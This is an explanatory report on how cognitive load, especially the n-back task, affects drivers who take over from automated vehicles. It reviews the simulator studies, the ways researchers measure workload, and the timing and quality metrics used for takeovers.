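# How N-Back Tasks and Other Cognitive Load Affect Drivers Taking Over from Automated Vehicles

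## What happens when an automated car asks its driver to take over?

A takeover is the switch from automated to manual control of a car. It begins with a takeover request, the automated driving system's signal for the driver to resume control, and ends when the driver has stabilized the car. The system sends a request when it encounters conditions it cannot handle, such as missing lane markings, a construction site or very bad weather. By then the driver may have spent half an hour doing something else.

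Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have timed these takeovers for well over a decade, mostly in driving simulators. Many of their experiments examine cognitive load, which is how much of a person's limited mental capacity, especially working memory, a task occupies. Working memory is the small store that keeps a phone number in mind while you dial it. A driver whose working memory is busy when the request arrives has less of it left for the road, but the experiments disagree on how much that matters.

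### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, the engineering body whose scale most of the industry uses, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. For takeovers, the important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise throughout, even though some systems allow hands off the wheel. At Level 3, the car drives and watches the road itself under set conditions, and the driver need only "remain available to take control when requested" (People's Daily Online, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026). Until then, the driver may turn to a non-driving task, meaning anything other than driving or supervising the car. Older papers call much the same arrangement "highly automated" or "conditionally automated" driving. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, as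 S&P Global (2026) explains in a market analysis, and carmakers have grown cautious partly for that reason.

Nearly all the hands-free systems that private buyers can get in late 2026 are Level 2. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S.*, puts General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in this class, along with Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, due in California at the end of the year. All four require an attentive driver. British drivers can also take their hands off the wheel on motorways (McNamara, 2026, *Hands-free assisted driving megatest*).

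Level 3 systems have become less available in Europe and America. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot reached the United States in late 2023 and was still the only Level 3 system there when the company paused it, according to InsideEVs. It worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph (WardsAuto), and gave drivers ten seconds to respond to a request (EVMagz). BMW has left its system out of the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but development continues, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. In China, by contrast, regulators gave their first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). BYD now has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests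 at 120 km/h* (2026). In America, General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*.

Most takeover experiments simulate Level 3, although Level 2 is what people actually drive. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues point out in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance* (2025) that far fewer experiments look at purely mental load under Level 2.

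### One takeover from start to finish

*How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* (Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues, 2014) describes a scene built in a BMW simulator. The automated car is doing 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway when two crashed cars with flashing warning lights appear in its lane. With 233 metres remaining, a high-pitched tone sounds and an icon changes in the instrument panel to ask the driver to take over. At that speed, the car will reach the wreck in seven seconds. This is the time budget, the time from the request until the car crashes or reaches the system's limit if nobody acts.

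A driver asked to take over usually looks at the road first. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, collected timings from earlier simulator studies, in which drivers typically looked at the road in under a second, touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds, and had a foot on the brake after about 1.5. At 33 metres per second, the car travels about 50 metres before a driver who takes 1.5 seconds touches the wheel, and the driver has not yet changed its speed or direction.

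During the same period, the driver has to work out what is going on by noticing the separate elements (the wreck, the lane it blocks, a van in the mirror) and fitting them into one picture. The driver then chooses an action. If the next lane is empty, the driver can change lanes. In the hardest scenario Radlmayr and colleagues staged, other vehicles filled both neighbouring lanes when the request came, and braking was at first the only option.

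Takeover time is the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. Radlmayr and colleagues measured it up to the point when the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. The takeover continues after that, because the driver still has to finish the manoeuvre and settle the car in a lane at a sensible speed. A driver who began late may brake very hard or swerve. Researchers call the safety and smoothness of the manoeuvre takeover quality, which can be poor even when the takeover time is short.

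Takeover time depends on the traffic, the warning, the driver's age and skill, and what the driver was doing beforehand, so there is no standard figure. In most of the studies that Zeeb and colleagues reviewed, average takeover times ranged from 2.1 to 4.1 seconds. One study found maximum times of 5.7 to 8.8 seconds.

### The process model: two tracks

Zeeb and colleagues proposed that much of the takeover happens in two parallel processes, rather than one step at a time as that account suggests. In one process, the driver achieves motor readiness by putting their hands on the wheel and feet at the pedals. In the other, the driver perceives the scene, updates a mental model of it and selects an action. If the driver was looking at a screen, this second process cannot properly start until their eyes reach the road. The driver can intervene only once both processes have finished. The idea draws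 on threaded cognition, a theory by Salvucci and Taatgen in which several activities can proceed together as long as they do not need the same perceptual, mental or motor resource.

Takeover time is roughly the time the driver needs to get into position or the time needed to look, understand and choose, whichever is longer. If cognitive load slows only the driver's thinking, it should delay braking or steering but not the moment the driver grasps the wheel.

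Zeeb and colleagues tested the model in a moving simulator at Daimler and analysed data from 89 drivers. The car drove itself behind a black SUV while the drivers typed short texts or searched the internet on the central display. To get used to the procedure, they first received two takeover requests with a comfortable time budget of 12 seconds. The third request came after about 26 minutes of automated driving and was an emergency. The SUV swerved away only 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle, and a convoy in the left lane prevented the drivers from following it. They had between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds to brake, depending on the version and taking into account the car's automatic braking.

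The researchers then sorted the drivers by where they had looked in the minute before that request. The longest stretch of looking away from the road averaged 44 seconds for the 20 drivers they labelled high-risk and just under nine seconds for the 33 they labelled low-risk.

Low-risk and high-risk drivers did not differ significantly in how quickly they looked up (0.69 seconds on average) or touched the wheel (1.14 seconds) after the request sounded. But low-risk drivers began braking after 1.63 seconds and high-risk drivers after 2.31, a difference of about 20 metres at motorway speed. Crashes involved 45% of the high-risk drivers and 15% of the low-risk drivers. Two drivers in the whole sample hit the broken-down vehicle, and the other crashes were with traffic in the left lane, which suggests that some drivers reacted late and also made the wrong decision.

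The model predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The drivers' own habits, rather than the experimenters, determined who was high-risk or low-risk, and people who stare at a screen for 44 seconds may differ from others in temperament, which the study did not measure. Also, 27 of the 89 drivers had already looked up before the request. Zeeb and colleagues left them out of the gaze timings but, judging by the sample sizes, kept them in the braking comparison. If most of them were low-risk drivers, part of that group's advantage came from having looked up early. The study also used hand contact with the wheel to measure physical readiness, although the response that mattered was braking.

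A follow-up with 79 drivers, *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), complicates the prediction. Zeeb and colleagues had drivers write an email, read the news or watch a video before a series of non-critical takeovers, while a control group had no task. Again, the tasks did not affect how soon drivers put their hands back on the wheel, and they hardly changed when drivers intervened. But the drivers who had been reading or watching strayed eight or nine centimetres further from the centre of the lane. It seems that a poor grasp of the scene can worsen steering without lengthening the takeover time.

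Both experiments used tasks that took drivers' eyes off the road. Neither tested a purely mental load, so applying these results to a driver whose working memory is full is an inference from the model.

### What the driver has to rebuild

The mental model on the second track comes from Endsley's work on situation awareness. Radlmayr and colleagues quote Endsley's 1988 definition of it as a person's "internal model of the world around" at any point in time. For example, a driver with good situation awareness who needs to change lanes would know before checking the mirror that a motorcycle has been just behind the car for the last minute.

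Drivers keep this model up to date in ordinary driving by constantly watching what the car does and correcting it. A driver who stops doing this because the car is driving itself is out of the loop. For example, a driver steering by hand through a windy stretch feels the gusts and adjusts their hold on the wheel. If the car has been steering, the driver first has to deal with the wind at the takeover.

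Zeeb and colleagues expected to find a limit to how long drivers would go without checking the road, and were surprised to find none. In their 2015 experiment, a single glance at the display lasted 12.6 seconds on average, with a median of 7.2. In a field study of manual driving, people typing addresses into a similar display looked at it for 1.1 seconds at a time. However, Zeeb and colleagues had encouraged the drivers to work on the tasks, and the experiment took place in a simulator, where the drivers were in no physical danger.

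Takeover researchers usually use Wickens's multiple resource theory, generally citing a 1984 version, to explain why a task can harm one part of a takeover and spare another. In this theory, the mind has several limited resources, and people can do two things at once as long as the two do not need the same one. A driver can follow a radio play while holding a lane, because listening and steering make different demands, but cannot read a message while watching the brake lights ahead, because both need the eyes. Remembering a string of digits needs neither eyes nor hands, so it should interfere with a takeover only where the driver has to think, such as when judging a gap or choosing between braking and steering.

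### Eyes off the road, mind off the road

Reading a text message is visual distraction, holding the phone is manual distraction, and working out what to reply is cognitive distraction. Most everyday tasks combine these kinds. The combination matters for the process model because holding a phone should delay the physical track, which the other kinds of distraction don't affect. Zeeb and colleagues expected this delay, so they gave their drivers a rotary knob to keep the manual demand low.

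Radlmayr and colleagues compared a task that takes drivers' eyes off the road with one that takes their minds off it. The visual task was the Surrogate Reference Task, a standard visual search on a screen. The mental one was an n-back task, in which a person recalls or matches the item presented a few steps earlier in a sequence. A driver who was looking at a screen starts to recover by glancing up, which a camera can record. A driver who was thinking about something else may already be looking at the wreck ahead when the tone sounds, so no visible movement shows when they start to think about it.

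Under Level 2 automation, a driver can watch the road as required and still be unready to take over. Goodridge and colleagues give the example of a driver who is deep in a hands-free phone call when the warning comes. They distinguish motoric readiness, which is having the body in position to take the controls, from cognitive readiness, which is having enough free mental capacity to deal with the situation. In a hands-off car, this driver may lack both while looking attentive. To study cognitive readiness alone, experimenters need a task that doesn't draw the eyes or body away from driving, which Goodridge and colleagues call a purely cognitive task. An n-back task qualifies if the driver hears the items and answers aloud.

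## What is an n-back task, and how does it load a driver?

In an n-back task, a person follows a steady stream of items, such as digits, and recalls the one that came n places earlier. Kirchner used the task in 1958 to study ageing. Three decades later, Dobbs and Rule had adults from their thirties to their nineties listen to digits and say aloud the one n places back, according to Kane and Conway's *The invention of n-back* (2016). Much driving research uses a similar spoken task, in the form that Mehler and Reimer set out in *An Initial Assessment of the Significance of Task Pacing*. Their group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it to put graded amounts of cognitive load on drivers.

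### The rules, worked through on five digits

Suppose a recorded voice reads out the digits 4, 7, 1, 9 and 3, one every 2.25 seconds. The table shows the driver's answer to each digit and what the driver must still remember afterwards.

| Digit heard | 0-back: says | 1-back: says | 1-back: still holds | 2-back: says | 2-back: still holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | nothing | 4 | nothing | 4 |
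| 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | nothing | 4, 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7, 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 1, 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 9, 3 |

In an n-back task, the driver hears a series of digits, such as 4, 7, 1. In 0-back, the driver repeats each digit and can then forget it. In 1-back, the driver stays silent after the 4, says "4" on hearing the 7, and remembers the 7 for the next turn. In 2-back, the driver stays silent until the third digit. On hearing the 1, the driver says "4", which can then be forgotten, and remembers the 7 and the 1.

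A 2-back requires remembering only two digits at a time, but it is difficult because they keep changing. Every 2.25 seconds, the driver has to take in a new digit, say an old one, drop it, and keep the remaining two in order. It is easy to lose track. When Monk, Jackson and colleagues (2011) trained students on a spoken 2-back in *N-backer*, they watched for students slipping into 1-back or 0-back. The students had to show that they could find their place again within three or four digits.

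### Why a higher n means a higher load

The voice, the digits and the pace are the same at every level. The driver also speaks almost as often, giving ten answers for every ten digits in 0-back, nine in 1-back and eight in 2-back. But the driver has to hold and update more in memory at each higher level, so Mehler and Reimer treat the levels as largely a manipulation of working memory.

This makes 0-back a useful control. Both tasks involve the same listening and talking, so if drivers do worse in 2-back than in 0-back, listening and talking cannot be the reason. Some takeover studies lack this control. Goodridge and colleagues at the University of Leeds compared 2-back with watching the road, so any difference could come from hearing and speaking as well as from remembering.

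Listening alone adds some load. Mehler and Reimer added a "blank-back", in which 38 young drivers in a simulator heard the digits but had nothing to remember or say. Their skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher than when they only drove. It rose further from 0-back to 2-back.

Unni, Ihme and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the Driver's Current Level of Working Memory Load*, note that load is thought to rise with n only until it reaches the person's working memory capacity, which varies between people. A 3-back could therefore be hard for one driver and impossible for another. Most of the takeover studies in this report stop at 2-back.

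A slower pace gives drivers more time for each answer but makes them remember each digit for longer, so pace might also affect workload. Mehler and Reimer tested the 1-back at intervals from 1.75 to 2.5 seconds and found no significant difference in rated workload, heart rate or skin conductance. Small differences in pace between studies are therefore unlikely to explain much, at least for young drivers doing the 1-back. The experiment did not vary the pace of the 2-back, where time pressure should have a larger effect.

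### Speaking, pressing a button or watching a tablet

Researchers use the name "n-back" for tasks with quite different physical demands. Spoken recall, as in the table, occupies only the ears and voice, although takeover requests usually include a sound too. In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave 42 drivers a spoken recall task at all three levels before takeovers. Goodridge and colleagues used the spoken 2-back.

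In matching versions, the driver compares the current item with the one n places back and presses a button if they are the same. Bakhchina, Arutyunova and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Capabilities of Eye Gaze Measures for Cognitive Load Evaluation*, played letters to people driving a simulator manually and put the button on the steering wheel. In their 2-back, drivers who heard O, E, O had to press at the second O. The eyes stay free here as well, but the driver recognises a letter rather than producing it, and the right response is usually to do nothing. An experimenter therefore cannot easily distinguish a driver who is tracking the letters and has found no match from one who has stopped listening, whereas a missing answer is obvious with spoken recall.

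*Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a visual n-back task. A tablet mounted in the car showed a three-by-three grid with a picture of a person in two of the squares. Each pattern appeared for half a second, with an interval of 2.5 seconds. The driver pressed "Hit" if the pattern matched the one n steps back and "Reject" if it did not.

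The 80 drivers in this experiment had to press the tablet screen for every pattern, and they missed a pattern if they glanced at the road at the wrong moment. When the takeover request came, they therefore had to look up from the tablet, move their hand back to the wheel and stop thinking about the task. They also had to end the task themselves, because it did not stop automatically. Their takeover times include all of these steps, so they do not measure the effect of mental load alone.

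Du and colleagues compared a 1-back task ("low load") with a 2-back task ("high load"), both on a tablet, and had no condition without a task. Both tasks kept the driver's eyes and hands busy, so the difference between the conditions should come mainly from memory and reflect memory load better than the raw times do. However, a driver struggling with the 2-back may be slower to look up, so part of the difference may come from looking up later. Spoken tasks avoid this delay because they don't use a tablet.

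### Accuracy, ratings and heartbeats

An n-back task is useful only if it loads drivers, and the simplest way to check is to count their mistakes. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers answered 98.5% of items correctly in 0-back, 85.2% in 1-back and 76.3% in 2-back. This decline suggests that the task became harder as intended. The researchers also took the scores as a sign that drivers were fully engaged. To encourage this, they had offered a bonus of up to 30 yuan for doing well on the cognitive tasks.

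Du and colleagues recorded a smaller drop in accuracy, from about 95% in 1-back to 89% in 2-back, and answers came about a twentieth of a second later. The smaller drop doesn't show that the tablet task was easier, because a random guess is right half the time with two buttons but one time in ten with ten digits.

A harder n-back task can increase workload without causing more mistakes. Young, Hsieh and Seaman, in *The Tactile Detection Response Task*, found that people made almost no mistakes on either 0-back or 1-back but rated the workload of 1-back about three times as high. They stayed accurate by trying harder. Counting errors therefore detects the load only when extra effort can no longer make up for it.

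Researchers try to measure the effort by asking drivers to rate it. They usually use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six workload scales, including mental demand. In the Leeds experiment, the average mental demand rating roughly doubled, from 39 out of 100 without the task to 79 with the 2-back. But drivers gave only one rating after each drive of about 35 minutes, which included ten takeover requests and several minutes of manual driving, so the rating describes the whole drive rather than the moment of any one request. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring that moment by collecting a rating after every takeover and reminding drivers each time to judge only the period before it.

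Bakhchina and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 685 drivers. They could tell from NASA-TLX answers whether drivers had been doing an n-back while driving on the highway, with up to 81% accuracy. This is good evidence that people feel the load, though they also know that the experimenter has just given them a difficult task, and may answer accordingly.

Bodily measures of cognitive load are harder to fake. Mehler, Reimer and Coughlin (2012) gave three levels of the spoken task to 108 drivers, in age groups from the twenties to the sixties, and found that heart rate and skin conductance both rose. During the blank-back, however, skin conductance rose while heart rate stayed about the same as in plain driving, possibly because the heart tends to slow when people take in information. A steady heart rate is therefore poor evidence that a driver is under no cognitive load.

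### The Detection Response Task

Unlike these checks, the Detection Response Task measures how much attention the driver has left. *Road vehicles* (2016), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out the procedure. A signal comes on at unpredictable intervals of three to five seconds, and the driver presses a button as soon as they notice it. A press between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds after the signal counts as a hit. The experimenter compares response times and hit rates with and without the task being studied. Slower responses and more misses indicate a higher cognitive load.

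The signal can be a small light on a stalk attached to the driver's head, a light in the view ahead, or a vibration against the skin. The vibration suits n-back research best because the driver can notice it wherever they are looking.

Young and colleagues tested the vibrating version with 16 people who steered along to a video of real driving in a laboratory and 15 who drove on an open road. Moving from 0-back to 1-back slowed responses by 90 milliseconds in the laboratory and 135 on the road, and misses rose by four and five percentage points, respectively. Since listening and speaking were the same in both tasks, this is some of the clearest evidence that holding one more digit in memory takes attention away from something else. The groups were small, though, and the margins of error are too wide to conclude that the effect is larger on the road.

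The same people also did an easy and a hard version of the Surrogate Reference Task, the visual search on a screen. The harder search did not slow their responses to the vibration. Young and colleagues took this as a preliminary sign that the test responds to thinking rather than looking, but they also suggested that people may have slowed the search down to protect their other tasks. The search had no fixed pace, and people spent 5.4 seconds on each hard screen and 1.6 seconds on each easy one. Drivers can't slow an n-back task this way, because the digits come at a fixed pace.

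A driver who presses the button more slowly will not necessarily brake more slowly in an emergency. ISO cautions that the results have no direct relationship to crash risk. In its example, a driver watches a pedestrian for several seconds, which hardly loads the mind but could make a crash much more likely. Bruyas and Dumont, in *Sensitivity of Detection Response Task (DRT) to the Driving Demand*, found that responses also slowed as driving became more demanding, so a comparison is fair only if drivers face the same road with and without the n-back.

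### How large the load is, and how stable

The broadest evidence that the n-back loads drivers comes from *A meta-analysis of the n-back task while driving* (Wittmann, von Janczewski and colleagues, 2021), which combined 20 studies with more than 800 participants and found a moderate to high average effect on cognitive workload. The effect was larger in simulators than on real roads, and smaller in more realistic simulators. It was also larger when the driving consisted of a lane-change task.

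Most takeover research is done in simulators, where the n-back may load drivers more than it would in a real car. The average also shows only that the n-back raises drivers' mental workload, not whether drivers under higher workload take over badly.

The load from a given n-back task, such as the 2-back, can fall with practice. In *N-back Temporal Stability*, Wheatley, Crabtree and colleagues followed ten people through 26 on-road sessions with a spoken n-back. Accuracy rose from about 54% to 93%, while detection responses became faster and rated workload fell. In a second experiment, people with earlier practice did just as well on new digit sequences as on old ones, so they had not simply memorised the answers but had apparently found a better way of doing the task.

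This is awkward because driving researchers use the n-back as a reference for calibrating the Detection Response Task, as Cooper and Strayer (2019) explain in *The Auditory N-back Task*. If the n-back gets easier with practice, a score that meant "as demanding as an n-back" in the first session means something different in the twentieth. Few takeover experiments last that long, but Wang and colleagues' drivers each did nine drives with an n-back. The researchers varied the order between drivers, which spreads the effect of practice evenly over the conditions but doesn't remove it. Differences in training may also partly explain why accuracy at the same n varies so much between studies.

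### Does the driver keep going after the request?

A driver who hears a takeover request can stop doing the n-back without consequence, and the two digits still in memory soon fade. If most drivers do this, the experiment measures how quickly people recover from cognitive load rather than how they drive under it. A result of "no effect" could then mean either that the load was harmless or that drivers were no longer under it.

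The usual checks, n-back accuracy and responses to a detection signal, can't show whether a driver stays loaded during a takeover, because they measure load over a longer period than a takeover lasts. A response usually takes two to four seconds. At one digit every 2.25 seconds, the driver hears only one or two digits in that time, and a detection signal presented every three to five seconds may not appear at all. High accuracy over the preceding minutes shows only that the driver was loaded when the request arrived.

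Instructions can affect which task drivers put first. Du and colleagues told drivers to end the n-back task and take over immediately, but also promised an extra 20 dollars to those whose n-back scores ranked in the top ten. That gave drivers some reason to finish one more pattern first, especially since a delay in a simulator puts no one in danger. Young and colleagues looked for signs that drivers were neglecting one task in favour of another and found none, but their drivers were keeping to a lane, with no sudden event to force a choice.

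Unni and colleagues avoided the problem by building the n-back into the driving. Their drivers passed a new speed sign about every 20 seconds and had to drive at the speed shown n signs earlier, so anyone who gave up would soon be driving at the wrong speed. This cannot work in an automated car, which sets its own speed. It is more practical to record when each spoken answer comes, as the software by Monk and colleagues does. The timing would show whether a driver stopped answering at the tone, although a silent driver may still be rehearsing the last two digits.

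## How do researchers measure a takeover?

Most takeover experiments follow a similar routine. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, describe one with 57 drivers at Delft University of Technology. The drivers sat at a steering wheel and pedals in front of three screens and wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers explained the automated car and the n-back task, and everyone had a practice drive.

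Each driver then went through nine sessions. The car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at up to 100 km/h while the driver did an n-back task, matching the positions of a moving blue box. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps sounded and a warning appeared on the windscreen. The driver had to take control, change lanes to pass a collision seven seconds ahead, and hand the car back to the automation. Before the next session, the driver rated how risky the takeover had felt and whether there had been enough time. A final questionnaire asked about driving experience, trust in automation and attitudes to risk.

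The simulator recorded the pedals, the steering wheel and the car's position throughout. The 57 drivers each completed nine sessions, for a total of 513 takeovers, and the researchers analysed 466 of them. They dropped 16 because the driver had taken over before the request or forgotten to press the button for manual control, and 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment.

### Timing the response

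Every timing measure starts at the takeover request. Eyes-on-road time ends when the driver first looks at the road, and hands-on time ends when their hands reach the wheel. Brake reaction time ends when they press the brake. Takeover time ends at the first deliberate steering or pedal input.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same drivers. In the Delft experiment, drivers' awareness of their surroundings explained how soon they looked up and pressed the button, while their spare mental capacity better explained takeover time. An experimenter who records only hands-on time could therefore miss an effect of cognitive load on braking.

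Researchers also disagree about what counts as a deliberate input. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and listed ten end points for takeover time. The steering thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees and the brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10% of pedal travel. The most common choice was 2 degrees of steering or 10% braking, which Gold and colleagues in Munich used in 2013 and Radlmayr and colleagues kept. Du and colleagues also used 2 degrees of steering but required only a 1% change in the pedals.

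Other researchers time a different event. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, takeover time ends when the driver switches off the automation with the steering wheel, the brake or a virtual button on a screen beside the wheel. That study apparently covers the same 42 drivers as Wang and colleagues' n-back study. In *DeepTake* (2020), drivers had to press two buttons on the wheel at the same time to take over. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) calls the time to the first steering or brake input "reaction time" and the time to a 2-degree turn of the wheel "takeover time". In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), timing continues until the driver's steering is stable.

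In this example, a driver's foot brushes the accelerator 1.2 seconds after the takeover request. The driver brakes firmly at 1.8 seconds, which also switches off the automation, starts to steer around the obstacle at 2.9 seconds and is steering steadily by 5.5 seconds. The table shows the result each definition would give for this takeover.

| Definition used by | What stops the clock | Takeover time |
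|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Accelerator moves by 1% | 1.2 s |
| Radlmayr and colleagues | Brake passes 10% | 1.8 s |
| Wang and colleagues | Automation switches off | 1.8 s |
| *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* | Wheel turns by 2 degrees | 2.9 s |
| *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* | Steering becomes stable | 5.5 s |

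The choice of event often matters more than the exact threshold. A driver who stamps on the brake passes the 1% and 10% thresholds at almost the same time. The gap is longer for steering. A wheel turning at 20 degrees per second passes 2 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 10 degrees after 0.5 seconds.

Switch-off times depend heavily on how the car works. Du and colleagues' simulated car turned off its automation at the moment of the request, so this measure would have been zero for everyone. The car in Goodridge and colleagues' simulator kept driving itself for up to ten seconds. During piloting, some drivers wanted to turn off the automation without touching the pedals or wheel, so the researchers strapped a small switch to the wheel. A driver who presses such a switch has noticed the request but may not yet have decided how to respond.

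*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of real cars with Level 2 systems and studied 6,206 closely. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation switched off in 65.6% of cases, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. It therefore matters little which of these two events researchers use when a driver takes over with the brake or wheel, but it matters much more when there is a separate button.

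Comparing loaded and unloaded drivers within one experiment is safer than comparing average times from different experiments, because the same definition of a takeover applies to every driver. But if cognitive load makes people steer more gently, they will take longer to reach a 10-degree steering threshold, which will make their reactions look slower than they were.

### What a late reaction costs

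A takeover time means little without the time budget. In Radlmayr and colleagues' scene, the car is doing 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and the wreck is seven seconds, or 233 metres, ahead. If the driver stays in the lane and brakes steadily, the deceleration needed to stop in time is

deceleration = speed² / (2 × distance left).

| Driver starts braking after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
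| 2 s | 167 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 3 s | 133 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 4 s | 100 m | 5.6 m/s² |

The first figure is firm but ordinary braking, and the last is an emergency stop that a car can still manage on a dry road. A driver who waits five seconds would have to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is close to the car's limit.

The same delay also requires more extra braking when the driver is already slow to react. If cognitive load adds 0.2 seconds to a two-second reaction, the driver has to brake about 0.14 m/s² harder. If it adds 0.2 seconds to a four-second reaction, the increase is 0.4 m/s², nearly three times as much. An average delay that seems harmless may therefore matter a good deal for the slowest drivers, so the spread of takeover times is worth reporting as well as the mean.

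Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, argue for measuring takeover time relative to the time budget, with a measure they call the "takeover buffer". *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) uses a similar measure, the time budget remaining when the driver takes over, but calls it "takeover quality". Its second experiment uses the same term for reaction time.

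### Measuring the quality of the manoeuvre

The most common measure of how close a driver came to crashing is minimum time to collision. At any moment,

time to collision = gap / closing speed,

where the closing speed is how much faster the driver's car is going than whatever is ahead. The researcher calculates this throughout the manoeuvre and keeps the lowest value. A higher minimum usually means a safer takeover.

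Minimum time to collision is a harsh measure for a driver who stays in the lane and brakes. A driver who starts braking after two seconds, at exactly 3.3 m/s², stops with the bumper touching the wreck, and time to collision falls to zero, as it would in a crash. Braking at 5 m/s² from the same point leaves 56 metres to spare and a minimum of 4.7 seconds. Wang and Zhou show that time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration, relative to the vehicle ahead, exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. For a stationary wreck, that is twice the deceleration needed to stop. Time to collision can therefore fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash.

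The formula also assumes that both vehicles keep their present speeds, which is a poor assumption when the car in front is braking. Goodridge and colleagues placed a lead car 25 metres ahead, travelling at the same 70 mph as the driver's car, and made it brake when the request sounded. If the driver's car keeps its speed and the lead car slows at a rate *a*, the gap shrinks by ½*at*² after *t* seconds. The cars collide when this equals the original gap *d*, so

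*t* = √(2*d*/*a*).

With the lead car braking at 5.55 m/s², the cars would meet after √(50/5.55), or 3 seconds. At 2 m/s², they would meet after √(50/2), or 5 seconds. These are the experiment's two time budgets, which Goodridge and colleagues call times to collision. By the constant-speed formula, time to collision is infinite at the moment of the request, because the cars are travelling at the same speed. One second into the harder event, the gap is 22 metres and the closing speed is 5.55 m/s, so the formula gives a time to collision of 4 seconds, although the cars will actually meet in 2 seconds.

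Drivers may respond faster to the shorter time budget partly because the danger is more obvious, since a lead car that brakes at 5.55 m/s² grows much faster in their view.

Acceleration measures how violent the manoeuvre was. Drivers often brake and swerve together, so Du and colleagues combine the two directions:

maximum resulting acceleration = the highest value of √(*a*²longitudinal + *a*²lateral).

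Resulting acceleration combines a car's lengthwise and sideways acceleration. For example, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² while accelerating sideways at 4 m/s² has a resulting acceleration of 5 m/s². Researchers usually take a lower value as a sign of a smoother takeover, but a driver who does nothing also has a low value until the crash, so acceleration is meaningful only alongside a measure of how close the driver came to crashing.

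Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and passengers feel it as a jolt. Du and colleagues calculate its maximum with the same formula, replacing acceleration with jerk. Small errors in acceleration become large errors in jerk. Wang and colleagues' simulator records driving data 60 times a second, and at that rate an error of 0.1 m/s² between two readings appears as a jerk of 6 m/s³. Du and colleagues recommend filtering the signal in future studies.

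For steering, the usual measure is the standard deviation of lane position, which describes how much the car wanders from side to side:

SDLP = √[Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)² / (*n* − 1)],

where *y*ᵢ is the car's sideways position at each of *n* readings and *ȳ* is the average position. A car that holds a steady line half a metre off centre scores zero. A driver who changes lanes scores badly however smoothly they do it, so the measure suits takeovers in which the driver is supposed to stay in the lane.

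Researchers also have to choose how long to measure. Goodridge and colleagues measured lane position over the first 30 seconds of manual driving. Du and colleagues stopped measuring when the car reached the next lane, left the bend or passed the roadworks, or when the driver turned the automation back on. Measuring for longer can raise the recorded maximum, but it can also dilute an average with uneventful driving.

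Sometimes a paper's results don't seem to fit the measurement period it describes. Goodridge and colleagues say they averaged deceleration over the same 30 seconds, and they report about 3.2 m/s² after the more urgent events. A car slowing at that rate from 70 mph would stop in under ten seconds, so the average presumably covers only the time when the car was slowing down.

Collisions are the most obvious outcome to measure, but simulator studies often produce too few to compare. Only seven of the papers that Cao and colleagues reviewed counted collisions, while 17 used minimum time to collision and 19 used the standard deviation of lane position.

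### Choices that create or hide an effect

Even careful experiments can disagree if they measure slightly different things, such as when the non-driving task stops at the takeover request in one experiment but continues in another. In Du and colleagues' study, the n-back task continued after the request, so part of a driver's delay could come from finishing an answer. Having the car end the task automatically removes that delay but loses some realism, since a caller on the phone wouldn't stop talking when the car beeps.

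The comparison group matters just as much. In the Leeds experiment, drivers without a task had to watch the road. Under Level 3, a driver with no task may look out of the side window or grow drowsy, so an n-back may seem harmless only because drivers without one also took over poorly. Comparing 2-back with 1-back, as Du and colleagues did, avoids this problem but can only detect the effect of the extra load. If a 1-back already causes most of the impairment, the difference will be small.

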